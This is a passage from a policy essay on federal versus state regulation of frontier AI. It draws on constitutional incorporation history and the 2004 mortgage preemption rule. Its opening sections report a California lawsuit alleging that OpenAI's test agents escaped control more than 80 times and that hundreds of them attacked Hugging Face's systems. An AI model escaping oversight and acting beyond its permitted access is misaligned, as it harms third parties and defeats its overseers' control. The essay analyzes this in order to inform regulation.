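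Bonta therefore turned to much older laws when he sued on November 16, 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute on its first page. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices in any business, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A public nuisance is, roughly, conduct that endangers or disturbs a whole community, and a court can order whoever is responsible to end it.

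California alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without their usual safeguards, in an environment with exploitable flaws. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls on such tests while breaking its own internal policies. OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A company spokesman responded that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

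A federal ceiling would probably not have blocked this suit. GAAIA would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, including testing before release, but the Unfair Competition Law applies to businesses generally. The July FRONTIER Act also exempts general laws that do not target AI developers. The White House framework would let states enforce general consumer protection law but not regulate AI development, so the claim about misleading the public would be safer than the nuisance claim.

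The remedy might be harder to defend. If a judge ordered OpenAI to hire an outside assessor or report every escape to the state, OpenAI could argue that the order was a new state requirement on audits or reporting, which section 9 of the July bill would forbid. The state can also use the Unfair Competition Law to penalize a breach of another statute, but a claim based on a breach of SB 53 would fail once federal law displaced SB 53.

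The suit is therefore weaker evidence against a ceiling than it may seem. The effort to fix SB 53 is a better example. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted developers to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another company's security controls and expose that company's confidential information. Under section 9, California could not have added a duty to report such conduct, even at the request of a company it was regulating.

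General laws are also a poor substitute for a reporting duty, because they apply after the damage is done and the state has to find the facts itself. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. Under a better-drafted SB 53, the state would have had a report within 15 days.

### Are the states useful laboratories?

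Opponents of preemption often add that states can try different rules and learn from one another. Justice Louis Brandeis made the best-known version of this argument in his dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Oklahoma required a license to make and sell ice, and could refuse one if existing companies already met the demand. Liebmann built an ice plant in Oklahoma City without a license, and a licensed competitor sued to stop him. The Supreme Court ruled for Liebmann, six to two, holding that the law denied him the liberty to enter an ordinary business. Brandeis wrote that one brave state could "serve as a laboratory" if its people wanted, testing new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

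Brandeis was objecting to how the Court used the Due Process Clause, not to Congress displacing state law. He also didn't think states should be free to experiment with everything. In 1920 he had argued that the same clause protected free speech from the states, five years before the Court assumed that it did in *Gitlow*.

Supporters of a national rule can also point to Brandeis's last condition, that a state's experiment not put the rest of the country at risk. Oklahoma's ice licenses had little effect on Texas, but a model that escapes from a lab in a lenient state can do damage anywhere, and a strict state's limit on training would change the product that everyone else uses. This argument is much weaker against a duty to publish a safety plan or report an accident.

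A more basic problem is that the three state laws hardly differ. They use the same computing and revenue thresholds, so comparing them can't show whether those thresholds are right. Their reporting deadlines differ, but a developer will probably send every state the same report by the earliest one. Illinois's audits will cover the same few companies that operate in California and New York, so researchers will have no similar unaudited companies to compare them with. They could compare the companies' conduct before and after the audits begin in 2028, but AI will have changed so much by then that any effect would be hard to isolate.

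The states are not measuring much either. Starting in January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to publish a yearly anonymized summary of incident reports, and the attorney general to do the same for whistleblower reports. These summaries will count reports without measuring whether anyone is safer. If the state interprets the definition of an incident as it did for Hugging Face, its figures for 2026 could leave out all of the 80-odd times OpenAI lost control of its agents.

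Most of the other evidence concerns what companies publish, and it is not encouraging. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock calls xAI's SB 53 framework "barebones" and finds no realistic way for California to demand a better one. Another commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, the think tank where Bullock works, describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures under AB 2013, California's training-data law, as general. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still supports mandatory transparency as the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

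The states have been more useful as a source of tested legal text. New York copied much of California's law, Illinois added audits, and Bullock notes that GAAIA's drafters took some of its transparency provisions from SB 53 almost word for word. By then, the largest developers had been operating under that language for five months. This contribution is more like a pilot project than an experiment. It supports letting states legislate first, but that argument weakens once Congress has adopted what they tried.

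### Bullock's case for a narrower trade

Bullock thinks the states are the wrong level of government to do most of this work, but he opposed GAAIA because of what it would have taken from them.

Bullock starts with the possibility that AI will pose extremely serious national security problems within ten years, and perhaps within two. Serious regulation would then be necessary, he argues, and only the federal government has the expertise, money and constitutional authority for it. An agency can't develop that expertise in a few months, so Congress should start building one now. Otherwise the executive branch will improvise, as it did in June 2026, when the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Whether or not the danger justified this, Bullock objects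 that the government acted on doubtful legal authority and gave the company no due process.

He also argues that GAAIA's duties are better than the states', even where the wording is nearly the same. The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for safety frameworks by regulation, which would address companies that publish very little. The difference is larger for audits. Illinois requires auditors to be competent and to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but its law gives no agency explicit power to define these requirements. Because the developer chooses and pays the auditor, Bullock expects auditors to compete to be the least demanding, with only the uncertain threat of a lawsuit to restrain them. Under GAAIA, a lax assessor could lose its federal license.

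Bullock is probably right about audits that judge whether a model is safe enough, but he is less convincing about the audits Illinois requires, which mainly check whether a company has followed its own framework. A state can supervise these checks. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will administer the RAISE Act, has enforced detailed cybersecurity rules on banks and insurers since 2017, and the Federal Trade Commission drew on those rules when it revised its own in 2021. California's new registry may also make it easier to exclude bad auditors, though not until 2029.

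Bullock called GAAIA the best federal framework anyone had proposed but still judged it "net-negative" as written, because it would displace a broad and poorly defined set of state laws on AI development. It might preempt some child safety laws, for example, without setting any child safety rules of its own. He was more worried about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He expects that as models become more dangerous, states will enact rules that would have been politically impossible in 2026. Congress has also found it much harder than the states to pass AI laws, so a federal framework that was good enough for 2026 could remain in place long after it had become inadequate.

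Supporters of a ceiling can accept that forecast and argue that Congress should act before dozens of new state laws create the patchwork they fear. Which side is right depends on what those laws would contain, which nobody can know yet. Banning them all in advance seems reckless, but banning only the few kinds that Congress has replaced with federal law seems easier to defend.

Bullock wanted to limit preemption to that. He called it "a very reasonable compromise" to give up state laws on catastrophic-risk audits, transparency and incident reporting in exchange for strong federal versions. The July FRONTIER Act came much closer to this. He praised it as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" but said it still had flaws.

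However, the July bill would have preempted state laws by subject, whether or not it imposed the same duties. Suppose that in 2028 Illinois required developers to report near misses. The bill required no such reports, but section 9 would have blocked the Illinois rule because it concerned safety incidents. Under one-to-one preemption as defined here, the rule would stand until the federal government had a similar one.

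A bill that leaves more state law in force may also be harder to pass, because industry groups would have less reason to accept its audits. The industry group NetChoice supported GAAIA in general but told Roll Call that its auditing rules were too aggressive.

### Ending state duties before federal ones begin

Even a perfectly matched federal duty protects nobody until it is in operation. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on AI auditing, welcomed the July bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until "their federal replacements are ready", according to Lori Trahan's office's *What They’re Saying*. The bill did not do this. If it had become law on March 1, 2027, the dates would have been:

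| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | States can no longer enforce their own duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| August 28, 2027 | Deadline for the Under Secretary to set up federal incident reporting |
| March 1, 2028 | Latest date for large developers to publish a federal safety framework |

Suppose an AI agent escaped in May 2027 and injured someone. California, New York and Illinois could no longer demand a report, and the federal government might have no system for receiving one. The gap would last longer if the Under Secretary missed the August deadline, and federal agencies often miss deadlines.

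Trahan's revised bill should leave a smaller gap, but if it displaced weaker state rules immediately, California could still lose its fifteen-day rule before the federal deadline took effect.

Delaying preemption until each federal duty begins would close the gap, but someone has to decide when a duty has begun. A fixed date is simple, but the agency may not be ready by then. Letting the Commerce Department or the states decide raises the same worry about bias as letting them judge which of two rules is stronger.

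The statute could instead name events that anyone can check. State reporting duties might end on the day the federal office begins accepting reports, and state audits might end once each large developer has hired a licensed assessor. Developers would have to prepare for both systems for a few months, but the burden would be small because the duties are so similar. The weakness is that a federal office could accept every report without reading any, and Congress can test whether a program is running much more easily than whether it works well.

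It should also say what happens if the federal program stops running. GAAIA would have ended both CAISI's authority and its own preemption after three years, so the states could have taken over again. The July FRONTIER Act had no such end date, so if a later Congress stopped funding the Under Secretary's office, developers might face no effective federal or state oversight.

### How long the wait can be

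The history of incorporation is a strong warning to these groups about relying on a federal promise. After the states ratified the Fourteenth Amendment, the Supreme Court took 57 years to assume that the amendment protected free speech, 95 to require lawyers in state felony cases, and 151 to apply the ban on excessive fines to the states.

In the meantime, people had whatever protection their states gave them. If the amendment had barred states from appointing lawyers because a federal right was coming, poor defendants in Minnesota would also have had to wait for *Gideon*.

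Congress can put dates in a statute, so an AI law need not take nearly that long. But the same history also shows the danger of leaving the whole subject to the states. Florida was free to give Clarence Gideon a lawyer and refused. After the Court threw out the Colfax massacre convictions in 1876, Black citizens of Louisiana had to rely on a state that would not protect them. Waiting for a federal law does the most harm where a state does nothing, and 47 states have no frontier AI law.

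## Whether a federal minimum strengthened or weakened protection in the states

Supporters of a federal floor for AI promise that states could still demand more. Incorporation left states the same freedom, and state courts have used it unevenly over about sixty years.

### A second constitution in every state

Every state constitution has its own list of rights, and the state's highest court has the final say on what they mean. In *State Constitutions and the Protection of Individual Rights* (1977), Justice William Brennan urged state judges to use this power. He had championed selective incorporation, but a more conservative majority on the Supreme Court was now reading several of the incorporated rights narrowly.

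One of his examples came from New Jersey. The U.S. Supreme Court had held in 1973 that when someone who is not in custody agrees to a police search, prosecutors don't have to prove that the person knew they could refuse. New Jersey's high court required that proof under the state constitution, even though that constitution bans unreasonable searches in the same words as the Fourth Amendment.

Brennan also conceded that incorporation had at first discouraged such decisions. He wrote that while the Court was expanding federal rights in the 1960s, state courts "saw no reason to consider" what their own constitutions protected. He thought this was natural, since a defendant who could win under the new federal rule didn't need a state one.

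The Supreme Court cannot reverse a decision like New Jersey's, because it leaves a state judgment alone if the judgment rests on an "adequate and independent state ground". The ground is adequate if it would justify the result by itself, and independent if it doesn't depend on the state court's reading of federal law. Suppose a state court refuses to admit a gun as evidence because the search violated both the Fourth Amendment and the state constitution. Even if the Supreme Court disagreed about the Fourth Amendment, state law would still keep the gun out. The rule protects only decisions that give people more protection than the federal minimum. If the state court had admitted the gun, the defendant could still ask the Supreme Court to enforce the Fourth Amendment.

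State judges often cite both the state and federal constitutions without making clear which one decided the case. In *Michigan v. Long* (1983), sheriff's deputies came across David Long's car in a ditch, saw a hunting knife on the floor, searched the car and found marijuana. Michigan's highest court held the search unlawful, mentioning the state constitution twice but otherwise relying on federal law. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the deputies could search the passenger compartment for weapons. It also said it would treat an unclear state decision as a federal one unless the state court plainly stated otherwise. Justice John Paul Stevens objected that no federal interest was at stake when Michigan had merely given one of its citizens more protection than the federal Constitution required.

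A state court can satisfy *Long* with a single sentence, so the decision did not stop states from giving more protection than the federal minimum. But if state judges borrowed federal reasoning out of habit, the Supreme Court could now reverse a more protective result.

Jeffrey Sutton, a federal appeals judge, argues in *51 Imperfect Solutions* (2018) that lawyers still commonly raise only the federal claim. He compares this to a basketball player taking only one of two free throws. Some critics suspected that Brennan wanted state courts to deliver the liberal results he could no longer get from the U.S. Supreme Court. Sutton is harder to suspect of that motive because he recommends much the same practice and was appointed by President George W. Bush.

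### Illegally seized evidence before 1961

The exclusionary rule keeps illegally seized evidence out of criminal trials. It is a good test of how a federal minimum affects state protections because the states disagreed about the rule before the Supreme Court imposed it on them and again after the Court relaxed it.

The Court adopted the rule for federal trials in *Weeks v. United States* (1914). By then 27 states had considered the question, and only Iowa excluded such evidence. When *Wolf* left the choice to the states in 1949, Justice Felix Frankfurter attached a survey of their decisions to the Court's opinion. By then 16 states agreed with *Weeks* and 31 did not. Ten of the 16 had abandoned or worked around earlier decisions against the rule, while Iowa had stopped excluding the evidence. The survey slightly understated the rule's support, because it counted Texas among the 31 although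 its legislature had adopted an exclusionary rule in 1925.

Frankfurter took the disagreement as a reason not to impose one answer. He pointed out that people could sue officers who searched them illegally, and that a local community could put more pressure on its own police than on a distant federal force.

California was one of the 31. In *People v. Cahan* (1955), Los Angeles police, with their chief's permission, had broken into a house to hide microphones and catch bookmakers. Justice Roger Traynor, who had upheld the old approach in 1942, wrote for a four-to-three majority of the state's Supreme Court that the other remedies had completely failed. He added that because the new rule was California's own, state courts did not have to copy the "needless refinements" of the federal version. California courts soon let defendants object to an illegal search of someone else's property, which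 federal courts generally did not.

Cleveland police forced their way into Dollree Mapp's house in 1957 while looking for a bombing suspect, and arrested her over books and pictures they considered obscene. In *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court made the exclusionary rule binding on every state.

*Mapp* changed police work in the states that had lacked an exclusionary rule. Leonard Reisman, a deputy police commissioner in New York City, explained in 1965 that officers had seldom used search warrants because state courts admitted evidence seized without them. The reference article *Exclusionary Rule* describes a sharp rise in the use of warrants in such states after the decision. For twelve years before *Mapp*, *Wolf* had bound New York's police to the core of the Fourth Amendment, but they had faced very little penalty for violating it.

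More states would probably have adopted the rule without *Mapp*. By one count, 24 had it by 1961, eight more than in Frankfurter's survey. At that pace, the last state would have adopted it in the late 1990s. This is a crude projection, and some states might never have done so.

### What the rule may have cost

The even split let the economists Atkins and Rubin (2003) run something close to an experiment. In *Effects of Criminal Procedure on Crime Rates*, they used data from 1948 to 1967 to compare the 24 states that already had an exclusionary rule with the 24 on which *Mapp* imposed one, adjusting for population characteristics and other differences. Crime rose more in the second group. They attributed the additional rise to *Mapp*, because anything that raised crime nationwide should have affected both groups.

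They reasoned that police who could no longer use evidence from an illegal search would search less and use methods they considered less effective. Fewer criminals would then expect the police to catch them.

Rubin summarized the results in a 2009 op-ed, quoted in Prairie Pundit's *The high cost of the exclusionary rule* (2009):

| Crime | Estimated increase in states that had to adopt the rule |
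|---|---|
| Larceny | 3.9% |
| Auto theft | 4.4% |
| Burglary | 6.3% |
| Robbery | 7.7% |
| Assault | 18% |
| Murder | Small and not statistically significant |

On these figures, a state that would otherwise have had 10,000 robberies a year would have had about 10,770. Atkins and Rubin also found smaller increases in crime after *Gideon* and after *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), which requires police to warn suspects of their rights before questioning them in custody.

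The assault figure is the hardest to believe. Assault cases usually depend on what the victim and witnesses say, and Susan Bandes (2018), a law professor who defends the rule, points out that courts exclude evidence mostly in drug cases. An abstract of the paper by Rubin on the Independent Institute's website also gives a different figure for the increase in assaults, 30 percent, perhaps because it reflects a different version of the model.

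The two groups of states may also have differed in ways the economists could not adjust for. New York, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Ohio and Massachusetts all lacked the rule before *Mapp*, and crime in their big industrial cities may have risen faster in the 1960s for unrelated reasons. But according to the abstract, the effect was greatest in smaller cities, which makes this explanation less likely.

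Rubin would prefer to make police departments pay damages for illegal searches. David Gold replied in *Exclusion or Damages* (Dorf on Law, 2009) that large payments would shrink police budgets and could also raise crime, and that Rubin had not compared damages with exclusion.

The study does not count the illegal searches that *Mapp* prevented, so it cannot show whether the rule did more good than harm. But if Atkins and Rubin are right about why crime rose, police in half the country must have searched less because of *Mapp*. Their study would then be evidence that the federal minimum protected people from searches but also increased crime.

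### When the Court relaxed the rule

In *United States v. Leon* (1984), police in Burbank, California, found drugs using a search warrant that a judge should not have issued, because the police had too little evidence of a crime. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that prosecutors could still use the drugs as evidence. Justice Byron White reasoned that the exclusionary rule exists to deter police misconduct, and that an officer who reasonably trusts a judge's warrant has committed none. This *good-faith exception* does not apply if the officer misled the judge, or if the evidence for the warrant was so weak that no reasonable officer would have relied on the warrant.

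The Court later widened the good-faith exception. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), Alabama officers had arrested a man on a warrant that a neighboring county's sheriff's office still listed by mistake, and the Court allowed the drugs and gun they found as evidence. The Congressional Research Service identifies applying the exception to a police employee's error, rather than a judge's, as a new step. *The Reality of the Good Faith Exception* (Tokson and Gentithes, 2025) argues that police now have a reason to stretch old precedents to cover new kinds of personal data, and to collect as much as possible before a court requires a warrant.

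Several state courts refused to adopt *Leon*'s good-faith exception. In *State v. Novembrino* (1987), New Jersey's Supreme Court threw out evidence of illegal betting from a gas station because the police had not had enough evidence for the warrant. It worried that officers would take less care over warrants if a bad one had no consequences. In *Commonwealth v. Edmunds* (1991), Pennsylvania police had obtained a warrant to look for marijuana without telling the judge when their informants had seen it. The state's Supreme Court held that Pennsylvania's exclusionary rule protects privacy as well as deterring police, so an officer's good faith did not make the evidence admissible. Wisconsin accepted the exception in *State v. Eason* (2001), but only if the police investigated substantially and had a specially trained officer or a government lawyer review the request for a warrant.

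The article *State Courts Reject Leon on State Constitutional Grounds* counted eight state high courts that had refused. The next table shows how some states that refused to follow *Leon*, and some that followed it, had treated illegally seized evidence before *Mapp*:

| State | Exclusionary rule before *Mapp* | Response to *Leon* under state law |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | None | Followed it in 1985 |
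| California | From 1955 | Followed it because of a 1982 vote |
| Florida | From 1922 | Followed it because of a 1982 vote |
| Idaho | From 1927 | Refused in 1992 |
| New Jersey | None | Refused in 1987 |
| New Mexico | None | Refused in 1993 |
| North Carolina | Partial, from 1937 | Refused in 1988, followed it in 2025 |
| Pennsylvania | None | Refused in 1991 |

New Jersey, New Mexico and Pennsylvania had rejected the exclusionary rule until the Supreme Court forced it on them in *Mapp*. A generation later, they kept a stronger version than the Court required, as did Connecticut, New York and Vermont. The New Jersey court explained that the federal rule had become part of the state's own law after 25 years of use. *Mapp* therefore had a lasting effect in these states, even where the Court later lowered the federal minimum.

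### The voters who tied their courts to the federal level

California and Florida had both adopted the rule on their own, and voters in both states later gave up the power to provide more protection than the federal version.

In June 1982, Californians approved Proposition 8, a package of crime measures that included a "Right to Truth-in-Evidence", which bars courts from excluding relevant evidence from criminal cases unless the legislature makes an exception by a two-thirds vote. The state's Supreme Court held in *In re Lance W.* (1985) that judges could now exclude evidence from an illegal search only if the U.S. Constitution required it. A search that met the federal standard could still violate California's constitution, but the prosecution could use the evidence. Defendants also lost the ability to object to searches of other people's property.

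That November, Floridians amended the search-and-seizure clause of their constitution to require state courts to interpret it as the U.S. Supreme Court interprets the Fourth Amendment. The Court's decision in *Leon* less than two years later therefore reduced protection in Florida too.

These votes made the federal minimum the maximum as well. Voters imposed that limit because they had decided that their own judges were excluding too much evidence. Neither Congress nor the Supreme Court had stopped either state from doing more. Voters might have been less willing to restrain those judges without a federal minimum to fall back on, though nobody can test that.

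Californians tried to go further in 1990 with Proposition 115, which would have tied most of criminal defendants' rights under the state constitution to their federal equivalents. The California Supreme Court struck down that part because such a large change to the constitution required more than a ballot initiative.

Judges can also give up stronger protection. In 1988 North Carolina's Supreme Court refused to adopt *Leon*'s good-faith exception, partly because the legislature had excluded some illegally seized evidence since 1937. In 2011 the legislature asked the court to reconsider, and in *State v. Rogers* (2025) it did. Police had tracked a suspect's cell phone under a court order issued without enough evidence. According to the UNC School of Government's *The Exclusionary Rule and its Discontents*, the court reasoned that the state constitution does not mention excluding evidence and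 that North Carolina courts had routinely admitted illegally seized evidence before *Mapp*. The earlier refusal had affected legal practice. Dixon (2026) notes in *The Good Faith Exception* that few lawyers in the state have any experience with the federal exception, because they did not need it for 37 years.

State courts have not always followed the U.S. Supreme Court. In *State v. Malecha* (2024), Minnesota's Supreme Court refused to extend the exception to an arrest on a warrant that a judge had already canceled, although the U.S. Supreme Court had allowed the evidence in a similar case.

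### Harlan's warning about dilution

Justice John Marshall Harlan thought incorporation could weaken the federal rights themselves. Under *Malloy*, an incorporated right had the same content in state and federal court. Harlan warned that if a federal rule was too demanding for some states, the justices would be tempted to relax it for everyone, and defendants in federal court would lose protection they already had.

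He soon had an example in the jury cases. The Court had said since 1898 that a jury under the Sixth Amendment has twelve members. Florida used six, except in death penalty cases. After *Duncan* applied the jury right to the states in 1968, the Court had to either make Florida change or decide that the Constitution had never required twelve.

In *Williams v. Florida* (1970), the Supreme Court allowed juries of six. Justice White called the number twelve "a historical accident". Justice Harlan would also have let Florida use six jurors, because he thought due process left the choice to the states. But he objected to "diluting constitutional protections within the federal system itself".

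White had also written *Duncan*, where he hinted at what might follow. He reassured the states that the decision was unlikely to force widespread changes, partly because the Court could always reconsider what the Sixth Amendment required. This is some of the clearest evidence for Harlan's theory, because White told the states that the right might shrink in the same opinion that extended it to them.

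The change also spread to federal courts. In *Colgrove v. Battin* (1973), the Supreme Court relied on *Williams* to approve six-person juries in federal civil cases, even though the civil jury right has never bound the states. Federal criminal defendants still get twelve jurors, but only under a rule of procedure that Congress or the courts could change.

The Court set a lower limit in *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), when it prohibited juries of five. It had reviewed research suggesting that smaller juries deliberate less well and are less likely to include members of minority groups. Much of that research compared juries of six with juries of twelve, so it was at least as good an argument against *Williams*. The Court has left *Williams* in place, declining to reconsider it in 2022 and 2024 over Justice Gorsuch's dissents.

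### Unanimous verdicts and the way back

Oregon let ten of twelve jurors convict. In *Apodaca v. Oregon* (1972), four justices concluded that the Sixth Amendment does not require unanimous verdicts in any court, and four concluded that it requires them in both state and federal courts. Justice Lewis Powell, who cast the deciding vote, was alone in thinking that the amendment required unanimity in federal trials but not in state ones.

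Powell's vote was meant to solve the dilution problem. He complained that giving a right identical content everywhere had weakened it in federal court. By letting the states provide less protection, he kept the federal rule intact. As a result, the right meant something different in Portland's federal courthouse than in the state courthouse nearby.

*Ramos* ended this arrangement in 2020. Evangelisto Ramos was serving life without parole in Louisiana after a jury convicted him of murder by a vote of ten to two. The Court held, six to three, that a state jury must be unanimous for the same reason a federal one must. Justice Gorsuch recounted the origins of the two states' rules. Louisiana had adopted its rule to make Black jurors' votes count for less, at an 1898 convention whose leaders openly sought white supremacy.

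The correction took 48 years and did not reach everyone. In *Edwards v. Vannoy* (2021), the Court refused to apply *Ramos* to prisoners whose ordinary appeals had already ended. The two affected states could still apply it to those prisoners themselves. Louisiana's Supreme Court declined to do so, but two months later Oregon's did in *Watkins v. Ackley* (2022).

Harlan was right about jury size but less clearly right about searches. *Leon* began as a federal prosecution, and several justices disliked the exclusionary rule in federal cases too. President Nixon appointed four justices between 1969 and 1972, and a more conservative Court might have narrowed defendants' rights even if those rights had never bound the states. Still, by 1984 most criminal cases in which courts applied the exclusionary rule were state cases, which made the rule more visible and controversial than when only federal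 agents had to follow it.

Sutton describes a milder form of the same pressure. He thinks the Supreme Court sometimes applies a "federalism discount", protecting a right less than it otherwise would because the rule has to work in fifty different states. A state court interpreting its own constitution has no such reason for caution.

The lower federal minimum for juries had little effect on most states. Fifty years after *Williams*, only six states used juries of fewer than twelve for some serious crimes. In 2018, when Louisiana's voters ended divided verdicts in such cases for new crimes, Oregon was still the only other state that allowed them. The other states already required twelve jurors and unanimous verdicts under their own law, and the Supreme Court's permission gave them no strong reason to change it.

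### How often states go higher

Refusals to follow *Leon* attract attention partly because they are unusual. Barry Latzer, a political scientist, examined criminal cases from the late 1960s through the 1980s in which state high courts had interpreted their own constitutions. In *The Hidden Conservatism of the State Court "Revolution"* (1991), he reported that the courts had adopted the U.S. Supreme Court's position about two-thirds of the time.

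A state court may follow the Supreme Court because it finds the reasoning persuasive, and courts that departed from it in a third of cases were not simply deferring. But Latzer counted only cases in which the state court reached the state constitutional question. In many others, the lawyers never raised that question, or the judges treated the two constitutions as the same without discussion, so state law added protection in a smaller share of all cases.

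In *The Failed Discourse of State Constitutionalism* (1992), the law professor James Gardner examined the reasoning in the constitutional decisions that the high courts of seven states issued in 1990. He found that the courts seldom relied on the state constitution and, when they did, rarely explained how it differed from the federal one.

The federal minimum helped people most in states where protection had been weakest, and it did much less to encourage states to go beyond it. Stronger state protections lasted best where they were already part of state law, as with twelve-person juries. Protections that state judges had created in response to federal decisions were more fragile, because voters or later judges could reduce them to the federal minimum.

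By that measure, California, New York and Illinois would be in a good position under a federal AI floor, since they already have statutes. The other 47 states would be more like the state courts Brennan described in the 1960s. They would be free to do more, but a new federal rule would have removed much of the pressure to try.

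## What federal floors and ceilings have done in other fields

A federal AI law would be more like the statutes on mortgages and air pollution than like the Bill of Rights, because it would regulate companies and Congress could amend it by ordinary legislation. Mortgages and air pollution have had floors and ceilings for decades, and both fields have data on loan defaults or pollutant levels.

### The 2004 rule that freed national banks

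An American bank can choose a state or a federal charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury Department, supervises federally chartered banks, known as national banks. Many mortgage lenders are independent companies that take no deposits and answer mainly to the states.

In 1994 Congress restricted the terms of very expensive mortgages, but it set the thresholds so high that the law reached only about 1 percent of subprime loans, which go to riskier borrowers. According to *Federal Preemption and Consumer Financial Protection* (Engel and McCoy, 2012), Congress then failed to act against predatory lending, states and cities passed their own laws, and lenders organized to defeat them. North Carolina enacted the first comprehensive state law in 1999, and by January 2007, 20 states and the District of Columbia had strong laws. These typically restricted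 fees for paying a loan off early, large lump sums due at the end, and loans to people who had no realistic way to repay.

In August 2003 the OCC declared that Georgia's law did not apply to one national bank and its subsidiaries. A general rule followed on February 12, 2004, exempting all national banks and their subsidiaries from most state laws on mortgage terms. Independent mortgage companies still had to obey those laws.

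The OCC argued that the growing number of state laws imposed heavy compliance costs, especially on smaller banks operating in several states. It also had a financial interest in the outcome, because fees from national banks fund nearly all of its work. The rule acted as a ceiling on state regulation. Federal examiners could still criticize a bank's lending or issue guidelines, but the binding federal rules were much weaker than the state laws they displaced.

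### What happened to the loans

The exemption divided lenders in the same state into two groups that economists could compare. *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) studied about 1.1 million subprime and similar mortgages that lenders made between 2002 and 2006 and sold to investors. It counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008.

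Lending standards were falling everywhere in these years, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have blamed the rule for a national trend. The researchers instead measured the odds of default in states with strong laws, relative to the odds for a national bank's loan in a state without one. They adjusted for credit scores, house prices, unemployment and other differences. They then calculated:

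Effect of preemption = (national banks' ratio after the rule ÷ their ratio before) ÷ (independent companies' ratio after ÷ their ratio before)

For fixed-rate refinancing loans from national banks, the odds of default before the rule were 35 percent lower where state law was strong, a ratio of 0.65. Afterward they were only 14 percent lower, a ratio of 0.86, so the ratio rose by about 32 percent. The independent companies' ratio also rose, by about 10 percent. Dividing 1.32 by 1.10 gives an effect of about 20 percent. About 12 in every 100 loans of this type in the sample defaulted, and a 20 percent increase in the odds would raise that to about 14.

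The effect was close to zero for adjustable-rate refinancing and absent for loans to buy a home. Ding and colleagues suggest that the exemption mattered less for purchase loans because state laws restricted them less. North Carolina's law, for example, covered only refinancing.

*The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), the published version of the study, reports its most robust results for adjustable-rate refinancing and calls its findings "initial evidence". The result deserves some caution because it moved from one type of loan to another between versions, but both versions find it in refinancing, where the state laws were strictest.

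The sample also leaves out mortgages that lenders kept on their own books and loans that ended in foreclosure or early repayment before December 2006. It can't fully establish whether existing national banks lowered their standards or risky lenders moved under the federal exemption. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC switched to national charters after the rule, and national banks bought independent mortgage companies. According to the Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, national banks' share of subprime lending in the states with stricter laws rose from 9 to 20 percent between 2004 and 2007. Which explanation is right hardly matters for judging the rule, since the exemption made both possible.

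Ding and colleagues may have understated the damage because the exempt banks competed with independent lenders. New Century, a large subprime lender still bound by state law, warned its investors that exempt rivals might take its customers. Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2016), in *Partial Deregulation and Competition*, found that national banks began charging more penalties for early repayment. In counties where those banks were strong, other lenders responded with interest-only payments and other risky features that the state laws had not restricted. Ding and colleagues subtracted any deterioration at the independent lenders as part of the general market trend, so if the exemption caused some of it, they subtracted too much.

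### A boom that looked like success

*Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2017) looked at whole counties. In states with strong laws, the rule should have mattered most in counties where national banks already made a large share of the loans. The paper measured the difference between those counties and counties where national banks made few loans, then subtracted the same difference in states without strong laws. The figures below compare the 10% of counties with the most national-bank lending to the 10% with the least.

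| | Boom, about 2004–2006 | Bust, about 2007–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual mortgage lending | At least 11% higher | 21% lower |
| House prices | Grew about 3 percentage points a year faster | Fell further |
| Jobs in shops, restaurants and similar local businesses | About 2% higher | Fell further |
| Borrowers at least 90 days late | About 30% lower | About 30% higher |

Two checks support the boom figures. Counties with many national banks had no such boom in states without strong laws, where the rule changed nothing. When Di Maggio and Kermani looked only at neighborhoods within ten miles of a border between a state with a strong law and a state without one, they found much the same pattern in lending and house prices as in their main results.

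The bust figures are weaker evidence. The counties with the biggest booms had the worst busts, but the economists say the 2004 rule can't be used to isolate what caused the bust. They also estimate that extra credit to risky borrowers explains 17 to 30 percent of the national rise and fall in house prices. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the effect they measured in these counties would hold across the country. County averages also can't show which families gained a home they kept and which lost one.

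Defaults in the affected counties stayed relatively low until 2007 because easy credit and rising prices kept struggling borrowers afloat. If the OCC's rule had expired after three years, as GAAIA's preemption of state AI laws would, officials would have had to decide on renewal by February 2007, and the default figures would have supported keeping the rule.

### How Congress rewrote the rule

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's main response to the financial crisis, kept some preemption for national banks but made it much harder to obtain. Federal law now overrides a state consumer finance law only if the state law discriminates against national banks, prevents or significantly interferes with their use of their federal powers, or is displaced by another federal law. A national bank's subsidiaries get no exemption. The OCC can no longer exempt banks from whole categories of state law.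 It must examine a particular state's law, or several with equivalent terms, support its conclusion with substantial evidence, and review that conclusion at least every five years.

National banks did keep one large advantage. They can still charge customers in every state the interest rates that their home state allows.

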